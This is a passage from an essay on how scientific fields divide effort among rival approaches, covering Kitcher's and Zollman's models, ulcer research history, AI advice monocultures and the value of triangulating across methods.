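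The gain also depends on whether the two approaches are likely to fail for the same reason. If A and B could each work independently of the other, with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, putting eleven researchers on A and nine on B would succeed with probability 0.74. If both approaches instead rely on a single assumption that is true with probability 0.6, and either can work if it is true, every split gives 0.60, the same as putting everyone on A.

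### Team size and deadlines

In the illustration the first researcher on an approach achieves more than any later one. Kitcher thought that this might be unrealistic, since people working on a new method may get almost nowhere until there are enough of them to build instruments and check each other's work. He therefore also considered a function that rises slowly, speeds up once a critical mass of researchers has gathered and then levels off. If s is the number of researchers at which a method reaches its ceiling a, the function is

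p(n) = a(3n²/s² − 2n³/s³)

for n up to s, and a from then on. The answer now depends on how s compares with the size of the field. With twenty researchers and the same odds of 0.6 and 0.4, the results are as follows.

| Researchers an approach needs to reach its ceiling | Best split between A and B | Chance of success with that split | Chance with everyone on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 and 10 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
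| 16 | 13 and 7 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 20 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If an approach needs all twenty researchers, an even split succeeds only half the time, which is worse than putting everyone on A. A field that cannot fully staff both approaches may still do best by dividing, as in the row for sixteen, because A gains little from its last few researchers and they are more useful on B. But once a single approach could use every researcher in the field, concentrating on one approach is always best in Kitcher's model. This gives some support to the view that researchers who keep dividing their effort never get far with anything, which is correct for fields that are small compared with the teams their problems need.

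A deadline has much the same effect as a smaller field. Kitcher's model cannot show this, because he assumed that the ratio between the methods' chances of success is the same over any period, but a simple extension can. In the original illustration, if only total working time matters, twenty people get as much done in a tenth of the time as two people would in all of it. With a tenth of the time, the best split is seventeen people on A and three on B. This succeeds with probability 0.274, compared with 0.271 if everyone works on A, so the gain is hardly worth the trouble of organising the split. An even split does worse than either, at 0.259. With less than about a fifteenth of the time, everyone should work on A.

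How quickly each approach progresses also matters. If researchers on B made progress twice as fast as those on A, a field with very little time should put everyone on B, even though A is more likely to work in the end. A deadline is therefore a reason to concentrate on the approach that can produce results in time, even if most researchers consider another more promising. AI alignment researchers who expect very capable systems within a few years face the same question.

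Kitcher also considers urgency in the choice between two theories, one of which is true. Let the favourite be true with probability q₁ and its rival with probability q₂. If everyone works on the true theory, the community gains u₁, and if everyone works on the false one it loses the same amount. If the community divides and finds out which theory is true, it gains a smaller amount, u₂. If it divides and the dispute remains open, it gains nothing. Suppose that there are enough scientists to give both theories a full chance, and that a true theory then overcomes its current problems with probability p. Dividing is better when

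p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁

For example, if p is 0.5 and u₂ is four-fifths of u₁, the community should divide as long as the favourite's probability is below 0.7. If having everyone on the right theory at once is much more valuable, u₁ is larger relative to u₂, and the community should concentrate at a lower probability.

I doubt that many fields match Kitcher's assumption that the loss from everyone accepting a false theory equals the gain from everyone accepting the true one. If medical researchers all adopt the wrong theory of a disease, patients may die from the wrong treatment. If the loss is three times the gain and the other numbers are unchanged, the community should keep its effort divided until the probability of the favoured theory reaches 0.85. Urgency can therefore be a reason either to unite behind one theory or to keep effort divided, depending on whether delay or a shared mistake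 does more damage.

### Can self-interest produce the split?

Nobody assigns scientists to approaches in the way these calculations suppose, but Kitcher suggests that ambition may distribute them instead. He imagines a neighbouring country whose chemists care only about winning a prize for finding the structure of the molecule. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize. A chemist's chance is therefore her method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, and she will switch if another method offers her a better chance.

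In the original illustration, when all twenty researchers work on A, each has a 3 per cent chance of the prize. The first to switch to B has a chance of more than 10 per cent. Others follow until twelve are on A and eight are on B, when nobody can gain by moving. The field's chance of success is then 0.947, close to the best possible 0.951, although none of the researchers is trying to help the field.

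This works less well for long shots. If the odds are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, a researcher who works on A with the other nineteen has a 4.5 per cent chance of the prize, but only 2.6 per cent if she works alone on B. So nobody switches to B, and the field misses most of the benefit of the fourteen-and-six split. Kitcher notes in a footnote that his result requires the weaker method's prospects not to be too small. This is a serious restriction, because a rival to a successful paradigm usually looks like a long shot.

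A field can also fail to split its effort when an approach needs a large team. Suppose, as in the first row of the table, that an approach needs ten researchers to reach its ceiling. A lone researcher who leaves A for B reduces her chance of the prize from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent, so everyone stays on A even though an even split would guarantee success. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. If five people move together, each has a 4 per cent chance, and others then improve their own chances by joining them, until the field settles at thirteen on A and seven on B, with a 0.91 chance of success. In this model, some local autocracy makes the community more flexible.

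Scientists usually receive credit under the priority rule, which gives it to the first to make a discovery and gives little or none to those who make it later, however close they were. Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that science has this rule because it allocates researchers efficiently when any success after the first brings society little additional benefit. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains how the rule affects individual choices. The chance of success draws researchers towards the most promising project, while the wish to finish first draws them towards projects with fewer competitors.

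Kitcher shows that scientists who share credit will spread out across approaches, sometimes close to the best split. Strevens instead compares reward schemes to find which one spreads them out by the right amount. One alternative to the priority rule, which he calls Marge, rewards scientists according to how much they raise their own project's probability of success. According to Romero's account of the argument in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017), researchers spread over several programmes whether or not the reward depends on coming first, but the priority rule sends more of them to the stronger programme.

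Suppose two programmes have independent chances of success of 0.6 and 0.4, and each is equally likely to be first if both succeed. If the weaker programme succeeds, there is a 30 per cent chance that the stronger one succeeded first. If the stronger programme succeeds, the chance that it was beaten is only 20 per cent. The priority rule therefore reduces the expected reward proportionally more for people on the weaker programme, which is right if a second success is worth nothing. In Kitcher's simplified model, neither programme can be beaten in this way because only one method can succeed.

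Strevens's conclusion depends on the second success being nearly worthless. Romero objects that a first result often turns out to be unreliable, and that other scientists find this out by trying to get it again. In one large project, researchers repeated published psychology experiments, and only about 39 per cent of the findings held up. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 11 per cent. The studies that failed had been cited about as often as those that held up, so the scientists who published them had already received much of their reward.

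I find this objection convincing for experimental fields. The priority rule may spread people well across new projects but leave too few checking old ones. A field that depends on it could have many rival approaches and still be slow to find errors in any of them.

Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, examines other ways the priority rule might fail to distribute scientists well. But a field doesn't have to rely on such incentives. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science also affect the distribution, along with the invisible hand. For example, if an approach that is unlikely to succeed still deserves six researchers, and none would choose it out of ambition, a funder can pay for six.

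### What researchers would have to know

Kitcher's egoists can calculate their chances only if they know what everyone else is working on and how likely each method is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* that real scientists seldom know either, and they test both assumptions with computer simulations in which each researcher chooses separately.

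In one set of simulations, Muldoon and Weisberg placed 500 researchers at random on a grid where distance stood for how readily people communicate. The researchers chose between two projects with the same maximum chance of success and the same total reward, but the harder one needed more people to reach that maximum. Each researcher was rewarded under the Marge scheme and could see only the choices of colleagues within a certain radius. When everyone could see everyone else, the results matched Strevens's model, in which a large enough field puts most of its people on the harder project. As the radius shrank, more researchers chose the easier project. At 12 units or less most of them did, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one.

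This is probably because researchers who see only part of a field behave as if it were smaller than it is. On a grid of this size, a researcher with a radius of 7 units sees about sixty of the 500. In Strevens's model, everyone in a small enough field should choose the easier project, and each of these researchers makes a choice that would be sensible in a field of sixty. The exact thresholds depend on how densely the researchers are packed, so we can't use them to estimate the size at which a real field would go wrong. But the direction of the error matters for fragility, because the poorly informed researchers in this simulation all made the same choice instead of scattering at random.

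Muldoon and Weisberg also dropped the assumption that researchers know the success functions. They conclude that the models are not robust when either assumption fails, and that under some conditions the outcome is the opposite of what the original models predict.

Their criticism undermines the claim that self-interest will lead a field to a good split. It does not affect the calculation of the best split, which depends on the number of researchers and the success functions, not on who knows them. A field may still do better by dividing its effort, but it can't count on ambitious people to arrange this when they don't know what their colleagues are doing. A funder with a good overview of the field could supply some of this information by publishing who is working on what.

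The prospects of each approach are harder to find out, but a field may not need to know them precisely. In the original illustration, putting ten researchers on each approach gives a 0.95 chance of success whatever the odds, since whichever approach can work has ten people on it. A planner who does not know whether A or B is better therefore has a reason to split the researchers evenly, provided that one of the approaches will work and ten people are enough for it. If an approach needs twenty, an even split gives only a 0.50 chance, and a field with even a rough idea of which approach is more likely to work should put everyone on that one. Planners often need to know how many people an approach requires more than how likely it is to succeed. The number of people may also be easier to estimate, because earlier projects of the same kind give some evidence of the staff and equipment required.

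The models also assume that the list of approaches is fixed. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) points out that the people who might invent a new theory could also be developing existing ones, so a field that assigns everyone to known approaches will never have any others. Stanford's worry about theories nobody has thought of therefore applies even to the best split.

The same paper proposes a model in which scientists can start new theories. The reward for contributing to a theory rises with the number of scientists working on it, because they can specialise. It falls as contributions accumulate, because the easier discoveries have already been made. When the rewards from existing theories become low enough, some scientists start new ones, and the simulated community repeatedly cycles between developing old theories and creating new ones. This suggests that a field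 should move more people to new approaches as the old ones yield less.

But the scientists in this model leave a theory because it has run out of easy discoveries. Researchers in a real field may keep publishing new results for decades while relying on a false assumption, and they would then see no drop in rewards to warn them. The models of Kitcher and Strevens also don't let researchers learn from one another's results as they go. Such learning can correct a bad choice or spread it through the whole field.

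## Can researchers settle on the wrong approach by learning from each other too quickly?

Learning from colleagues' results usually helps researchers. A doctor who hears about other doctors' patients, for example, learns faster than one who knows only about her own. But if everyone hears about the same unlucky result and gives up the better approach, nobody will keep testing it and find out that the result was due to chance.

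The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) reported that, in computer simulations, a community of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' experiments, though it then takes longer to reach the right conclusion.

### A model with two drugs

Zollman adapted his model from one by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with a group of doctors who can treat a disease with either of two drugs. They all know that drug A works half the time. Drug B is new, and they know only that it is either slightly better than A or slightly worse. In the simulation it is better. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is the better drug. Every round then has four steps:

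1. Each doctor picks the drug she thinks is better and gives it to a fixed number of patients.
2. She counts how many of them recover.
3. She shares the count with the doctors she is connected to and sees theirs.
4. She uses all these results to revise her belief about B by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

The simulation ends when all the doctors have chosen A or all are almost certain that B is better.

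To see how the last step works, suppose that B cures 60 per cent of patients if it is the better drug and 40 per cent if it is the worse. When k out of n patients recover on B, a doctor should multiply her odds that B is better by

1.5^(2k − n)

Suppose a doctor is 80 per cent confident that treatment B is better than A. If only four of the ten patients she treats with B recover, her confidence falls to 64 per cent and she goes on prescribing B. If a colleague also reports four recoveries out of ten with B, her confidence falls to 44 per cent and she switches to A.

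A doctor who prescribes A learns nothing new, because everyone already knows how well A works. Once every doctor has switched to A, no more evidence about B comes in and the group never finds its mistake. Doctors who overestimate B correct their error because they keep prescribing it and learning about it, but an underestimate may persist.

Zollman ran the model on networks of three to ten doctors. In the densest network, every doctor saw everyone else's results. In a ring, which is sparse, each doctor saw only two neighbours' results. He also tried every possible network of six doctors. Groups with more connections learned faster but settled on the worse drug more often.

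A simpler calculation shows why sharing can do harm. Suppose a treatment works 60 per cent of the time, and a research group drops it if it succeeds in fewer than half of the trials the group knows about. The chance of four or fewer successes in ten trials is 0.166. If five groups all rely on the same ten trials, the chance that they all drop the treatment is also 0.166. If each group runs its own ten trials and doesn't see the others' results, the chance that all five drop it is 0.166⁵, or about 0.0001. The groups could also pool their results and decide based on all fifty trials.

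| What the five groups rely on | Chance that a particular group drops the treatment | Chance that all five drop it |
|---|---|---|
| One shared set of ten trials | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Ten trials each, in isolation | 0.166 | 0.0001 |
| All fifty trials, pooled | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Isolation almost rules out the possibility that all five groups will drop the better treatment. But an isolated group is about three times as likely to drop it as a group that sees the pooled results, and there is a 60 per cent chance that at least one of the five will do so. That group then gives its patients a worse treatment until it hears from the others. Isolation therefore helps only if the groups eventually compare results, so that those who kept the better treatment can persuade those who dropped it to take it up again.

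### Stubborn researchers

In 2010 Zollman published a version of the model in which the doctors also differ in how firmly they hold their beliefs. A doctor's starting belief works like a memory of earlier patients. If she remembers six of ten patients recovering on B, she expects it to work 60 per cent of the time. Four recoveries in the next ten patients lower her estimate to 50 per cent. If she remembers 60 of 100 patients recovering, the same result lowers it only to 58 per cent.

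When the doctors were very stubborn, the ranking of the networks reversed. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results did best, because nobody gave up B after a few bad results and the shared evidence eventually persuaded everyone. Doctors who were both stubborn and poorly connected often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough to test them and then gives way to agreement. Either stubbornness or limited communication can produce it, but the two together can make the disagreement last indefinitely.

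This gives some support to Lakatos's view that scientists may stay with a programme that has fallen behind. Their persistence helps the field as long as they publish their findings and read those of others.

### How often does isolation help?

In Zollman's simulations, drug B worked 50.1 per cent of the time and drug A 50 per cent. This difference is so small that a doctor who gives B to a thousand patients has about a 46 per cent chance of seeing fewer than half recover. Misleading results are therefore nearly as common as accurate ones.

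Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with success rates for B of up to 70 per cent, batches of one to 6,000 patients and groups of four to 100 researchers. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times. The ring did noticeably better than the fully connected network only when a small group of researchers collected little data at a time on two almost equally good treatments. Otherwise, the ring just took longer to reach the same answer.

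These conditions make the finding less alarming. It takes about a million patients to distinguish a success rate of 50.1 per cent from one of 50 per cent with any confidence, but only about a hundred to distinguish 60 per cent from 50. When the rates are as close as 50.1 and 50, though, a doctor who picks the worse drug fails only one extra patient in a thousand. In this model, isolation is therefore most useful where the wrong choice does the least harm. Zollman's model leaves out the possibility that an approach only slightly better today could lead to much better ones later, which could make the choice matter a great deal. Since the advantage of the ring disappears when researchers collect more data at a time, a funder could pay for larger studies and leave everyone free to communicate.

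Rosenstock and colleagues think the model describes something that might happen in a real community and that deserves further investigation. Zollman (2025) concludes that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe, because the relationship depends on the community and on what its members are trying to learn.

### Did one study mislead ulcer researchers?

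Zollman's historical example was research on peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. Two bacteriologists blamed bacteria for them in 1875, but for much of the twentieth century doctors treated ulcers by reducing stomach acid. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later discovered that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause. Marshall was so frustrated by his colleagues' disbelief that he drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Warren won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005.

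On the usual account, a single study caused the delay. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria living in the stomachs of the more than a thousand people he had examined. He had used a stain that does not show *Helicobacter* well. Zollman argued that the study was too influential. If fewer researchers had read it, or more of them had stubbornly refused to believe it, some might have kept looking for bacteria, and the field might not have lost about thirty years.

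Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether anyone was still pursuing the bacterial hypothesis when Palmer published. They searched a medical database for English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers and analysed the text of 162. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained "acid" or a related word. Radomski and colleagues conclude that researchers had largely abandoned the hypothesis before Palmer's study.

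They suggest several reasons why. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. One of the bacteriologists, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection spread from places such as the teeth and tonsils, and recommended surgery that was dangerous and impractical. In the 1940s surgeons began treating ulcers successfully by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Many doctors also attributed the wartime increase in ulcers among soldiers to stress.

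Their search left out work in other languages, and the database holds few articles from the early 1940s. The search also cannot show whether Palmer's study discouraged people from returning to the hypothesis after 1954. But it is strong evidence against the claim that he ended a thriving line of research, and nobody had offered comparable evidence for that claim.

The case also involves a different kind of error from the one in Zollman's model. His simulated doctors are misled by unlucky results, and more data would correct them, but Palmer would have missed the bacteria in another thousand patients. The field needed somebody to use a different stain. Two researchers had already pointed out in 1940 that the usual stain was unsuitable, and Palmer cited their paper. Radomski and colleagues argue that a widely read study is also more likely to attract criticism. Zollman's model leaves this out,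 since his doctors take every result at face value.

The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, by all reports very successfully, but he could not get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. His stubbornness kept the better treatment available to his own patients, but without publication, other doctors learned nothing from it.

Ulcer research is still an example of fragility, but the field had more than one theory. In the decade before Palmer's study, researchers were considering acid, stress, personality, diet and combinations of these. Having many theories did not help them, because hardly anyone was working on the one that turned out to be right.

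### Searching for approaches nobody has tried

Zollman's doctors choose between two known drugs, but researchers more often have to put together an approach from many smaller choices, and the best combination may be one that nobody has tried. Modellers picture this as a landscape in which each point is a possible approach and its height is how well that approach works. A researcher climbs by making small changes and keeping those that help. She gets stuck on a low hill when every small change makes things worse, even if there is a higher hill elsewhere.

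In one common version, the NK landscape, an approach consists of N yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on K of the others. If K is zero, a researcher can get each decision right separately. With higher values of K, she may have to change several at once. For example, suppose a drug works fairly well at a low dose every day and very well at a high dose once a week, but is toxic at a high dose every day and does nothing at a low dose once a week. A laboratory that starts with a low daily dose, changes one thing at a time and keeps only the changes that help will never reach the best treatment.

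David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) simulated groups whose members searched for solutions and copied more successful neighbours. On complex problems, groups that spread information efficiently did better at first but ended up with worse solutions, because everyone copied the same promising approach and refined only that one.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) describes one in which Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd gave teams of six a task where each invention built on earlier ones. Teams whose members all saw each other's inventions failed to discover the most advanced technologies, and less connected teams were much more likely to succeed. But in experiments by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, poor connections were generally a disadvantage. The difference may be partly due to the design of Derex and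 Boyd's task, in which a team that explored too little at the start lost some of its later options.

Researchers may be able to avoid this problem without being cut off from each other. In *Better than Best*, Jingyi Wu simulated groups whose members sometimes copied a randomly chosen solution that was better than their own. These groups could outperform groups whose members always copied the best solution available. Members could still learn from everyone else, but they did not all converge on the same solution at once.

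Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon (2009) asked what kinds of researchers a field needs. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg's short account of his research, describes their framework as a landscape that scientists learn about by exploring. Some of their simulated scientists were followers, who preferred approaches that had already worked for others, and some were mavericks, who avoided anything that others had tried. The mavericks made much more progress, and adding a few of them to a population of followers greatly improved its results.

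Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson (2015) found errors behind these conclusions. They argued that deliberately seeking novelty is not necessarily the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown that a field benefits from mixing strategies. Their own simulations also gave reasons to doubt the value of copying others on complex landscapes. Their correction therefore weakens the case for mavericks without resolving Lazer and Friedman's worry.

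Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) made the best-known argument for diversity in this literature, that a varied group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best individuals. In their simulations, solvers searched a ring of random numbers for high values. Each solver had a few fixed step sizes, such as two, five and nine places, and moved whenever a step led to a higher number. When one solver got stuck, another took over. The best individuals tended to use similar steps and got stuck in the same places, so groups chosen at random often did better.

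Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect. The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected that it is close to trivial. The theorem assumes that wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can make progress, so a large enough random group is bound to reach it. The group of the best solvers, meanwhile, consists in effect of copies of one person, and the extra copies add nothing. She thought the simulations showed the value of randomness more than of diversity.

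Other modellers later repeated the contest on smoother landscapes, where neighbouring points have similar heights, and the groups of able individuals often won. Expertise hardly exists on a random landscape, because success at one problem doesn't predict success at the next. So in a field where people can become good at a whole class of problems, the Hong and Page model gives little reason to prefer variety to skill.

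### Taking advice from the same AI system

Scientists who use the same AI tools may copy each other without knowing it. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) used an NK landscape to study when this would do harm. They simulated communities of 100 research teams facing N = 20 decisions, which allow just over a million strategies, with K set to 5 or 9. An AI system could advise the teams on ten decisions, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to involve patients. Each team had the expertise to explore only five, ten or fifteen decisions by itself.

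In every round, a team copied its most successful neighbour, tried changing one decision or asked the AI. It kept a change only if its results improved, and a failed attempt still used up the round.

One version of the AI gave every team the same advice: copy the ten AI-related decisions of whichever team was currently doing best. Whether this helped depended mainly on how closely the two sets of decisions were linked. With K at 9, the value of each decision depends on itself and nine others. If on average eight or more of these ten belonged to the same set, uniform advice improved the final results, at least when teams used it in moderation. With seven or fewer, it made little difference, and heavy use did harm. The leading team's way of analysing data, for example, may work only because of how it recruits patients, so teams that recruit differently would gain nothing by copying it.

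Uniform AI advice reduced the variety of strategies by about 25 per cent on average. This was not always bad, because teams sometimes converged on a good solution. More capable teams, which could explore fifteen decisions by themselves, made large early gains with uniform advice but often ended up worse off than similar teams without AI. Teams that could explore only five kept a small benefit. Funders who judged such a tool by its first few years of results might therefore approve of it in the fields it would later hold back.

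Another version gave personalised advice, telling each team which single change to the ten AI-related decisions would help most, given everything else the team was doing. This improved results on a much wider range of problems, and with light use it preserved or slightly increased variety. Fazelpour and colleagues also tried giving each team the decisions of a randomly chosen team from the top tenth. That helped only on problems where the two sets of decisions were nearly independent, although it did slightly better than personalised advice when they were fully independent.

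Unlike any real system, the personalised one knew each team's methods completely and predicted the effect of every change perfectly. A version that made errors did only slightly worse, but the simulated teams always recognised bad advice at once. Real researchers may take years to discover that a recommended method misled them, especially if they asked for advice because they lacked the expertise to judge it.

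Personalised advice helped teams most when they concentrated their own exploration on the decisions the AI could not help with. A laboratory that adopts such a tool may therefore need more people who are good at making those decisions.

### When somebody profits from disagreement

A variety of views can also help a bad idea persist, and some people have reason to want that. Tobacco companies, for instance, funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. Such research can be sound and still mislead the public about smoking.

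James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner (2020) added policymakers and a propagandist to Zollman's model. The scientists do honest experiments and share the results with each other. The propagandist shows the policymakers only the results that happen to favour the worse option. Even policymakers who reason correctly from everything they see can become confident in the wrong answer while the scientists agree on the right one.

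Some studies give misleading results by chance, and a propagandist can select them. Suppose researchers test a treatment that works 60 per cent of the time in a hundred studies of ten patients each. On average, the treatment will fail more often than it succeeds in about seventeen of the studies. If they instead put the same thousand patients into ten studies of a hundred, there is an 84 per cent chance that this will not happen in any of them. Many small independent studies protect a field from relying entirely on one unlucky result, but they also produce more misleading results for a propagandist to select.

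Holman and Bruner (2017) showed how a company can bias a field without corrupting any scientists. When scientists use different methods, the company can fund those whose methods favour its products, and they then publish more and become more influential. One of their examples is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Some researchers judged the drugs by whether they suppressed the irregular beats, which they did, but a large trial later found that the drugs increased deaths.

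*Social and cognitive diversity in science* (Rolin, Koskinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a related model by Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, in which a company learns from experience which scientists to fund. The company can challenge a consensus more easily when the scientists are more varied. The modellers suggest allocating some research money at random to counter this.

These models make it harder to judge a field by the number of approaches in it. In an earlier paper, Holman and Bruner found that a researcher with a permanent bias can prevent a group from ever agreeing. This researcher may look just like one of Zollman's useful stubborn ones. The useful ones eventually change their minds, but observers can't see that while the dispute is still going on. They can more easily find out who pays for the research.

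### Which kinds of diversity can institutions promote?

Wu and O'Connor considered which mechanisms in these models would make sensible policies and rejected limiting communication. Scientists want to share their work, and keeping them apart would delay solving every problem that is easier than it looked. It could also divide a field into camps that never agree. Wu and O'Connor made an exception for temporary isolation. The four Event Horizon Telescope teams that produced images of a black hole worked separately, each with its own method, until they met to compare pictures.

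Wu and O'Connor do not recommend encouraging stubbornness either, although it helps in the models. Institutions have little control over how stubborn people are, and scientists who refuse to accept a consensus may damage public trust in science.

Their most practical proposal is to give most of a field's funding to the approaches that look best and reserve a smaller share for others. Laboratories cannot easily change direction once they have bought equipment and trained staff, so funders should give long-term grants to those already working on less popular approaches. Funders may also need to compensate the researchers in these laboratories, who are less likely to make a discovery and get credit for it. Where experts disagree about which approaches are promising, funders could award some grants by lottery, with better odds for the favourites.

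This works best in fields with one or a few large public funders. In the United States, businesses pay for 72 per cent of research and development, and they have their own priorities. Medicine has a further limit, because doctors should not enrol patients in a trial of a treatment they believe to be worse. But when doctors disagree about which treatment is better, a funder can support some on each side and let them all prescribe what they think best.

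Wu and O'Connor also want companies to share their research, perhaps after a delay. In one of Wu's models, a small group that reads everyone else's results but does not share its own reaches the truth more often than the rest. The others have less evidence, so they spend longer testing poor options, and the secretive group learns from the results. Making companies share would spread the benefits more fairly, but it would not by itself increase the variety of approaches. On Zollman's account, the extra information might lead everyone to agree sooner.

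The third proposal is to recruit researchers from a wider range of backgrounds and promote the work of those whose colleagues tend to ignore them. Wu's simulations suggest that ignored researchers can form more accurate beliefs because they learn from everyone's results, while the dominant group learns only from its own. The dominant group would therefore gain by listening to them. This proposal is less risky than the others because it is worth doing for fairness even if it doesn't affect research as the models predict.

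How much variety a funder should pay for depends on the kind of problem the field has. If researchers are choosing between two independent treatments, they can drop the worse one once they have tested it properly. If the problem is more like a landscape with many hills, a clearly inferior approach may still be worth pursuing because it may lead to something better. Wu and O'Connor give the example of a drug that does little by itself but is extremely effective in combination with another therapy. Disappointing trials of the drug alone would not reveal this, so the field would find the combination only if somebody kept working on the drug.

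## Does agreement between different methods make a result more reliable?

A second method can be useful even while the first is working well, because researchers can use each to check the other. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* gives the example of Jean Perrin's argument for atoms. Perrin pointed out that thirteen ways of measuring the number of molecules in a mole gave much the same answer, which would be a strange coincidence if there were no molecules to count.

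Philosophers call a result robust if people reach it by several different means. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, explained the appeal of such results with a short calculation in 1981. If each of n methods gives a wrong result with probability p, and the methods err independently, the probability that all of them are wrong is pⁿ. For three methods that are each wrong a fifth of the time, that is 0.2³, or 0.008. The calculation depends on the assumption of independence, and most of the later debate is about that assumption.

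### Repeating a study and triangulating

Scientists often respond to doubts about a finding by having another team repeat the study. In *Robust research needs many lines of evidence*, the psychologist Marcus Munafò and the epidemiologist George Davey Smith (2018) argue that this is not enough, because a team that repeats a skewed study will repeat its error. For example, biologists often monitor the activity of cells by making them produce a fluorescent protein. Some compounds tested this way have turned out to be fluorescent themselves, in which case every laboratory that runs the test will see the same misleading glow.

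Munafò and Davey Smith recommend triangulation, which means testing one claim with methods whose likely errors have different sources. A biologist who distrusted the glow could measure the cells' activity without using light. Critics of uniformity in machine learning have since used the same argument.

Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith argue in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (2016) that triangulation is especially convincing when the likely errors would push the results in opposite directions. Suppose that richer people eat more fish in one country and poorer people eat more of it in another. Since wealth tends to go with good health, fish would look healthier than it is in the first country and less healthy than it is in the second. If people who eat fish live longer in both countries, wealth cannot be the whole explanation.

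Disagreement between methods can be just as informative. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure that biologists named the mesosome. When they prepared their samples in other ways, the structure did not reliably appear, and they concluded that the original preparation had created it. They could have kept using the original technique for years without discovering this.

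### How much does a second method add?

Suppose that each of two methods gives a positive result 80 per cent of the time when an effect exists and 20 per cent when it does not. Before using either method, researchers think the effect is as likely as not. A positive result is four times as likely when the effect exists as when it does not, so Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by four. One positive result raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.80. If the methods' errors are independent, a second positive result raises the odds to 16:1, a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. If the methods share all their errors, the second result always matches the first, so the probability stays at 0.80.

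Most pairs of methods fall somewhere in between. Let s be the chance that the second method simply reproduces the first one's result, right or wrong, and suppose that otherwise it errs independently. Two positive reports then multiply the odds by

(0.64 + 0.16s) / (0.04 + 0.16s)

When s is one half, the odds are 6:1 and the probability is 0.86, so moderate overlap removes more than half of what the second method would have added.

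Overlap also makes mistakes harder to detect. If the first method detects an effect that does not exist, an independent second method will contradict that result 80 per cent of the time, while one that shares all the first method's errors will never contradict it.

Adding more methods does not solve the problem if they all share a weakness. In the last column of this table, there is a 5 per cent chance of a shared fault that gives every method a positive result whether or not there is an effect. Otherwise the methods err independently, as before.

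| Methods used, all reporting an effect | Probability of the effect if errors are independent | Probability with a 5 per cent chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.88 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.75 |

If the methods may share a fault, ten positive reports out of ten are weaker evidence than one report alone. Ten independent methods that each miss a real effect a fifth of the time would all detect it only about 11 per cent of the time. Perfect agreement is therefore a little suspicious, and a shared fault becomes a plausible explanation for it. AI developers who combine several safety methods have a similar problem if the methods fail under the same conditions.

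A field might also do better to spend its money on improving one method. If researchers could make a single method right 95 per cent of the time, one positive report would raise the probability to 0.95, slightly more than two independent positive reports from the weaker methods. The two weaker methods would also contradict each other about a third of the time, leaving researchers back at even odds. But the single method is better only if it is right 95 per cent of the time, which may be difficult to check without another method. Health researchers often don't have this choice. Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith, in *Evidence Triangulation in Health Research*, point out that the perfect study, a large and varied randomised trial that tracks every relevant outcome, is rarely feasible.

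### What if all the models are false?

The biologist Richard Levins had proposed a similar strategy for theoretical work in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Ecologists have to simplify so much that all their models are partly false, and they often cannot tell whether a conclusion reflects nature or a simplification. Levins suggested studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the results they share, which he called "the intersection of independent lies".

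For example, he used three models to ask how species evolve when their environment varies unpredictably. One had only two kinds of habitat, another had a continuous range, and the third added a simple genetic system. All three suggested that such species come to tolerate a wider range of conditions.

Levins also described a case where agreement was misleading. Two models implied that species that multiply faster have smaller average populations. But in both models, a high growth rate also made an overcrowded population crash faster, an unintended effect that may not occur in real animals. Adding predators to the simpler model could reverse the result.

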